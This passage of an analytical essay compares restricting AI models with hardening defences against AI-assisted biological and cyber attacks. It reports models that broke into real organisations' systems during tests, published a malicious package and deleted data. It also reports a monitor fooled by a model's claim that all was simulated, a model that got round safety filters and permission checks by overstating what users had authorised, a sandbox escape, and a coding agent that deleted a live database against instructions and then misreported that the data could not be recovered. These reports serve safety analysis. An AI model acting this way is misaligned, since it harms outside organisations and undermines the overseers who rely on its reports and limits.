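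Other defences are closer to hardening. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. Laboratories can test sewage for unusual viruses, which gives hospitals more warning. Good ventilation and stockpiled masks slow many airborne diseases, including new ones. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI, and most also help against natural epidemics. But screening DNA orders works only if nearly every supplier does it, and comparing orders with known sequences is less useful against a new organism.

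How urgent it is to restrict models therefore depends on how much they help someone make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

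Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them than of the others reached nearly every intermediate step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62). These models may have helped novices a little, but they probably didn't help them enormously.

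Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners couldn't spot the errors as a specialist might have. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where all the work took place on a computer, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent with AI. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.

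The contrast suggests that a lack of practical skill was still a barrier in 2025, even for people with better answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill at using them keep improving. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. And a trial of novices doesn't measure how much a model would help a trained biologist.

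Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

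Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the higher threshold in November either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model. One of the two tasks concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

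Mowshowitz, who reviews each new model's safety report, agrees with the verdict but doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in advance. He also asks what score would have crossed the threshold. That is a fair complaint, because Anthropic is judging its own product, and a company that doesn't name a number beforehand can choose one after seeing the results.

Since the models already have CB-1 capabilities, much of the protection comes from restricting what the public version will do, which also affects honest scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, which has looser limits.

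The case for restricting access to AI models is stronger for biology than for hacking. If attackers get a hacking tool early, many of their victims can patch their systems and restore backups, but deaths in an epidemic are irreversible. Restriction will still work only for a limited time if open-weight models catch up in biology as they have in cybersecurity. After that, vaccines, screening and early detection would have to provide most of the protection, and all of them take years to build.

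### Models that entered real systems during tests

AI models can also do harm without anyone asking them to. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises that the security company Irregular had built. In each exercise, a model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The table follows the assessment that Anthropic published in September.

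| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied users' data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
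| An unreleased research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided it was in a copy of the whole internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe what their instructions told them. In September the company said it had trusted the models' explanations too much. It had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies given the same evidence without the earlier history were much more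 likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly.

McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after the first report, concludes that basic containment still decides the outcome. He had said the same about an OpenAI test agent that escaped its sandbox and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But a model that stopped when it saw a real company's data would also have prevented most of the harm. Both the open connection and the model's behaviour were necessary, so the capability claim and the infrastructure claim each explain part of what happened.

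AI agents can't always be isolated from the internet, because much of the work that companies want from them requires a connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no configuration mistake to fix. Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real systems.

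The closest equivalent to a patch for a model is more training. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement, but it falls short of a software patch. A programmer can usually find the faulty line in PHP and check that the new version no longer contains it. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the behaviour in the model's training, and it can only measure how often the behaviour recurs in simulations, which the models may recognise as such.

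### Whether a capable system could get around any defence

As far as Anthropic could tell, its models had no aim beyond the exercise and didn't try to hide what they did. People who fear losing control of AI worry about a worse case, in which a system much more capable than today's has aims that its makers would want to stop it from pursuing.

One argument against relying on hardening is that people design defences against the attacks they can think of, so a system that is better than they are at finding attacks will find some they missed. If a defence stands between the system and its aims, the system has a reason to search for these attacks, and it needs only one that works. It can also behave well until it finds one, so tests may give no warning. On this view, better defences only raise the skill needed to defeat them, and the lasting protection is to avoid building such a system until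 somebody knows how to give it acceptable aims.

Mild versions of several of these steps have already occurred. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 failed to meet one requirement for opening an account, so it found another way to open one. Anthropic later showed that run to a monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour. The monitor raised no alarm because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated, so it failed for the same reason as the model. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

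Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, when trying to finish a user's task during ordinary use inside the company, had worked around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses Anthropic monitored, but at a million responses a day, a rate just below that limit would mean almost a hundred cases. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden side task undetected. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low.

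The usual reply is that some limits, such as restricted permissions and slow, reversible processes, don't depend on outwitting the system. Suppose a bank lets a model draft payments, but two people must approve each large one and the bank holds the money for a day. The model can't move a large sum on its own, however well it plans, and staff have time to cancel a payment that looks wrong.

One incident shows both the danger of deployed agents and how infrastructure can limit the damage. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his public account, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he did. Replit announced that it would separate its agents' development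 databases from live ones. The agent had too much access, but its serious mistake didn't cause a permanent loss because the deletion was reversible.

This reply is weaker where harm can't be undone, as with a released virus or a secret that thousands of people have copied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It concludes that its safeguards are likely to prevent both kinds of catastrophe when the misalignment is known or appears only in some situations. For severe misalignment that is pervasive and undetected, it lowers that to "somewhat likely", though it considers such misalignment very unlikely in Anthropic's current models. People who fear losing control of AI worry most about this last case. The report also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

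Permissions can also fail, because the software that enforces them has flaws and the people who enforce them grant exceptions. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, though Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Every limit makes an agent less useful, so companies have a reason to relax it once the agent has worked well for a few months. If a bank requires two people to approve payments, both may tire of the task and start approving them without reading.

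GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, and Anthropic's live monitors caught the behaviour that its other monitor missed. Good barriers therefore contain the models of 2026 reasonably well. This evidence is a much weaker guide to how barriers would perform against a system that is far better at finding flaws and is patiently looking for a way out, because nobody has knowingly tested a defence against one. The loss-of-control argument is best seen as a reason not to assume that today's barriers would hold against much more capable systems.

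### AI models as shared components

Limiting each agent's permissions does little if thousands of organisations use the same model and it stops working or makes the same mistake for all of them. A popular model is a shared component, as Log4j was. Bianchi and colleagues thought interacting AI systems would eventually produce one of Perrow's normal accidents.

The US export order of June 2026 left Anthropic's customers without Fable 5 for almost three weeks, which showed on a small scale what losing a shared model can involve. By comparison, the November outage of Microsoft's email service lasted less than a day. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order took effect, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models were still available. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much more disruptive. Because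 the order was a form of model restriction, the restriction itself caused a small infrastructure failure.

A hosted model is easier to repair than Log4j in one respect, because the company that runs it can update it for every customer at once, and nobody has to find old copies. But a bad change can reach everyone just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. It may also be harder to notice than a crash, because a model that has become slightly worse at reading medical notes will keep producing confident answers.

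Using one model to check another's work is a common precaution, but a copy of the same model may miss the same mistakes, just as two backups running the same software can fail together. A reviewer model from another company should help, but perhaps less than buyers hope, because rival products can go wrong in similar ways. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all got into real systems during tests.

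A company can avoid some of this dependence by running its own copy of an open-weight model, which no government order or provider's outage can switch off. But the company has to find and install improved versions itself, so copies with known faults could stay in use for years, as copies of Log4j have.

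## How restriction and hardening affect each other

After maintainers publish a patch, restricting capable models can slow attackers building an exploit, and hardening can help owners install the patch faster. How much each measure helps depends on the other, as a simple model with invented numbers illustrates.

### A race between patch and exploit

Let N be the number of systems that run the flawed software, and s the share whose owners will never install the patch. The remaining owners patch at a steady rate and take τ days on average. Attackers need a days to build an exploit. When they have it, the number of systems still exposed is

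N[s + (1 − s)e^(−a/τ)]

The first term in the brackets is the share of systems that will never get the patch, and the second is the share that will get it but hasn't yet. Restriction can lengthen a, while hardening shortens τ and lowers s. The table uses a million systems and assumes at first that every owner patches eventually, so s is 0.

| Average patching time (τ) | Exposed if attackers need 1 day | Exposed if attackers need 20 days | Saved by the delay |
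|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 967,000 | 513,000 | 454,000 |
| 3 days | 717,000 | 1,300 | 715,000 |
| 0.2 days (about 5 hours) | 6,700 | Almost none | 6,700 |

If patching takes 30 days and attackers need one day, delaying the attackers protects 454,000 systems, and cutting patching time to three days protects 251,000. Doing both protects 966,000, which is 261,000 more than the sum of the separate effects. A delay helps only the owners who patch during it, and more of them do so when patching is quick. But if patching takes five hours, nearly everyone is safe before the attackers finish, so a delay protects almost no additional systems. Hardening thus makes restriction more useful at first and eventually makes it unnecessary. In this example, the delay protects the most systems, about 811,000, when patching takes about six days.

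The table doesn't show that restriction is better than hardening, because the example makes attackers 20 times slower but patching only 10 times faster. When s is 0, only the ratio of a to τ matters, so a tenfold change in either would save the same number.

The comparison also depends on how we measure exposure. If attackers can hit every exposed system on the first day, the right measure is the number of systems exposed at that moment. Many attackers work through their targets over weeks, though, and for them the total time systems spend exposed is a better measure. With slow patching and fast attackers, that total is 29 million machine-days. The delay alone cuts it to 15.4 million, and faster patching alone cuts it to 2.1 million. On this measure, combining the two saves less than the sum of their separate savings, because faster patching already removes most of the exposure that the delay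 would have prevented. Restriction therefore adds most to hardening when the main fear is a sudden mass attack.

If a fifth of owners never patch, 200,000 systems stay exposed however long attackers take. With three-day patching and a 20-day delay, about 201,000 are exposed, so a longer delay would protect at most about 1,000 more, while halving the share that never patch would protect about 100,000. With 30-day patching and one-day attackers, the same halving would protect only about 3,300 systems on the day the exploit appears, because most other owners would not have patched by then either. Most of its benefit would come over the following years, when abandoned systems would otherwise remain exposed.

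### What real patching times imply

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, fitted a more detailed model of this race to past data. Half of systems got a typical patch within about 100 days, which corresponds to a τ of 144. The share of systems that attackers could exploit peaked at 41 percent after 55 days and was still 8.5 percent after a year. Slow patching removes much of the benefit of restriction. With a τ of 144 in the simpler formula, lengthening the attackers' time from 1 day to 20 protects 123,000 systems in a million. Verizon's more recent median of 43 days implies a τ of about 62, and the same delay then protects about 260,000.

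Lohn and Jackson also compared the effects of speeding up each step. Installing patches faster helped much more than writing them faster, which made the least difference because maintainers had a patch ready for 78 percent of vulnerabilities before disclosing them. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where they did the work, installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about 25 percent. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without AI.

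This is a good reason to spend on installing patches before spending on tools that write them automatically, at least for ordinary flaws. PHP was an exception, because its developers spent two years unable to agree on a fix. Averages across thousands of vulnerabilities can hide the few for which writing the patch is the hard part.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the period after a patch is released, so it omits attackers who find the flaw before then. Installing patches faster doesn't help against these attackers, but restricting the models they would use to search for flaws may help, as may isolation and code with fewer flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a continuing supply of flaws that defenders must find and patch quickly enough to keep up with attackers. The slower of these two steps sets the limit, so speeding up the other may achieve little. For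 the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, patching was clearly the slower step, so more scanning would have been a poor use of additional money.

The formula also treats each flaw separately, although in practice many reports arriving at once slow every repair. It also omits cascades, in which a break-in at one system helps attackers reach the next. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated both effects in networks of 260 connected systems. When people found flaws faster than they could repair them, the backlog grew and urgent repairs waited behind trivial ones. Faghani also compared two kinds of hardening with discovery at eight times its normal rate. Each was scored by how much of the network attackers had compromised, weighted by importance, so a lower score is better. Doubling repair capacity gave 0.66, weakening the links between systems by 60 percent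 gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62.

According to Faghani's abstract, separating systems can work better than faster repair in networks with hubs, but in these results, which come from a network with hubs, faster repair worked better. The networks are artificial, so even the ranking may not hold for a real company.

Real systems also differ in importance. The formula counts an abandoned blog and a government password server equally, though a break-in at the server could be thousands of times worse. An organisation that patches its most important machines on the first day can therefore be much safer than its average patching time suggests.

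Finally, restrictions can slow defenders. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's test agent in July 2026. The investigators asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the investigators used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. In the formula, if a restriction doubles both the attackers' time and patching time, just as many systems are exposed when the exploit appears, and they stay exposed for twice as long.

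*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes this point more generally. A spy agency may be able to steal a restricted model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small water company can't. If determined attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do, restriction gives those attackers an advantage. Restriction may still be worthwhile, because many less determined attackers would have no substitute. Vetted access can reduce the problem if defenders get it before an emergency.

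### Using the time that restriction buys

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why restriction weakens with time. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given ability falls quickly. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few large computing centres, but to keep criminals from getting a particular ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, it has to watch more people each year. As an early example of the falling cost, Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

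Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Society can lengthen it by delaying the ability's spread or by recognising earlier that the ability is coming. Forecasting has an advantage over restriction because it takes no tools away from honest users, but someone has to act on the forecast. At the end of August 2026, *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a warning from more than 100 organisations. The PHP emergency came seven weeks later, which was enough time for an organisation to list its servers but not to replace the old ones.

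Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* and its comparison with fissile material, but she accepts short, targeted delays. Bernardi and colleagues likewise recommend staged release to give society time to adapt. They divide adaptation into making harmful uses harder or more costly, preventing those uses from succeeding, and reducing the damage when they succeed. In the formula, only the second kind clearly shortens τ or lowers s. The third, which includes backup power and practised repair, still helps when attackers have an exploit before any patch exists.

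They also cite an estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation. That share would be too low for AI, at least for software. A tonne of carbon dioxide that a factory doesn't emit stays out of the air, but if one company withholds an AI capability, another will probably offer it within months.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. In its game, a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only to find the flaw and build an exploit. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders about as badly off as before. Giving defenders Mythos Preview while attackers still had the previous model lowered the frequency to 0.26. The best head start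 for defenders with Mythos Preview was about 168 days.

Their case for a head start is more convincing than the number of days they give. AI models playing security experts estimated how capable each model was, and the game included at most three flaws. In a version with one flaw instead of two, the best head start fell to 84 days. The game also leaves out the possibility that attackers get an equivalent model from someone else during the head start, which is a large omission when several companies release similar models within weeks of each other.

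Commey includes that possibility and calculates the chance that defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders have a one-year head start and need two years on average to deploy, while attackers need three months on average to find a substitute. The defenders' chance of success is 11 percent, and even an unlimited head start would raise it only to 11.1 percent. If defenders also needed three months on average, the same one-year head start would give them a 50 percent chance.

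Combining restriction and hardening brings an extra saving only while both are in effect. Suppose a serious flaw appears every month for three years. Restriction slows attackers for the first six months, until an open-weight model catches up, and a programme to speed up patching takes a year to start working, so the two never overlap. With the numbers in the table, restriction protects 454,000 systems from each of six flaws, or 2.7 million in total, counting a system once for each flaw it is protected from. Faster patching protects 251,000 from each of 24 flaws, or 6 million.

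Hardening has a larger effect here because it lasts, though it has none in the first year. Restriction ends six months before faster patching begins, so the extra 261,000 per flaw never appears. Each month of overlap would add it. The best measures to combine with a short restriction are therefore those that work within weeks, such as paying maintainers to clear a backlog or helping operators patch their most exposed machines.

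### Whether better tools for everyone favour defence

If restriction only delays the spread of capable models, it matters whether attackers or defenders gain more once both have them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing effort on both sides helps attackers first and defenders later. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find x of them at random. On average, attackers then find x(10 − x)/10 flaws that defenders miss. That is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and zero when both find all ten. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, then falls because defenders miss fewer of them.

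If this is right, restriction is most valuable early, when better tools for everyone would still help attackers more than defenders. Later, restriction could do harm by keeping defenders from finding the last few flaws. It is hard to know where on the curve we are, or whether software ever reaches the end of it.

Lohn and Jackson give a reason to doubt that defenders will soon run out of flaws to find. Simple automated testing tools stopped finding new flaws after a few months, but people in paid bug-hunting programmes kept finding them at a slowly falling rate, with no sign of running out. If the models of 2026 search as inventively as people do, defenders may wait a very long time before few flaws are left. The evidence so far is mixed, since Mythos Preview found only one more flaw in curl but thousands elsewhere. Programmers also keep adding flaws, which the simple version of Garfinkel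 and Dafoe's argument leaves out.

Cost is another obstacle. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that running the best models on all their software may become too expensive for defenders, while attackers can still afford to search one part of it. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if they use similar automated tools. The PHP case gives this some support, since separate teams using AI reported the same underlying problem within two weeks.

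The biggest gap in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is the assumption that a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it. This was a reasonable simplification for modelling the discovery of unknown flaws, but the flaws in Log4j and PHP did their damage after defenders knew about them. Even if defenders found every flaw, systems whose owners never patch would remain vulnerable.

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* makes a similar forecast for different reasons. Attackers gain at first because defenders adopt AI slowly, and defenders gain later because large organisations have more data to train defensive tools on. That later advantage would go mainly to big companies and their customers, so a small utility might face better-equipped attackers for years without benefiting much from it.

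*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths from conflict don't measure the offence-defence balance, in reply to people who doubt that the balance changes much because those deaths show no long-run trend. Break-in counts don't measure it either, because a low count may mean that defence has become easier or only that organisations are spending far more on it.

### Comparing the two as investments

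| | Restriction | Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little public money, but honest users lose useful tools | Large and continuing, spread across many organisations |
| Speed | Days | Hours for some patches, years for safer code and new equipment |
| Reversibility | Easy to lift, but nobody can reimpose it on published weights | Owners can undo most changes, but not recover the money |
| Who must act | A few companies and governments | Maintainers and a very large number of operators |
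| Benefit if AI progress disappoints | Small | Still protects against human attackers, existing models and accidents |

Restriction takes little effort only while it is brief and covers few models. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though these weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. A lasting limit on AI would have to control files that anyone can copy. Restriction is also harder to reverse than it looks. The Stimson Center warns that countries that lose access to American models may turn to Chinese ones, and they might not switch back when the restriction ends.

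Hardening has the opposite problem, because nobody can order it all at once. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says every organisation that uses business software needs to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. The advice is sensible, but a plan that requires everyone to act will in practice protect mainly the organisations that were already fairly careful.

If AI progress is slower than expected, hardening is a much better investment, since neither the Log4j emergency nor the CrowdStrike outage was caused by an AI model. If progress is much faster than expected, restriction becomes more valuable. Toner admits that adaptation might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made models that people had already downloaded far better at hacking. Restriction wouldn't help in the second case either, because people would already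 have the models.

Evidence that most attackers rely on hosted models and give up when they lose access would favour putting more money into restriction. So would open-weight models falling further behind at building exploits, or owners patching in days instead of weeks, which would let them use the delay that restriction creates. Restriction is also more useful when casual attackers could do more damage. Commey compared four ways of releasing a model under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model restricted was best in 2.5 percent of the cases with the least casual misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most. These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but it makes sense that restriction does better as casual misuse increases.

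Other findings would favour hardening. A longer list of approved users won't help much if open-weight models catch up before defenders finish their repairs, if patches are waiting for someone to write or install them, or if investigators trace most break-ins to machines that nobody maintains.

The formula also suggests judging any delay by the number of systems that owners will patch during one more day of it. With 30-day patching, an extra day protects about 32,000 systems in a million at the start and about 17,000 after 20 days. With three-day patching, it protects only about 360 after 20 days. A government or company could estimate this number from internet scans and compare it with the burden another day of restriction would place on honest users.
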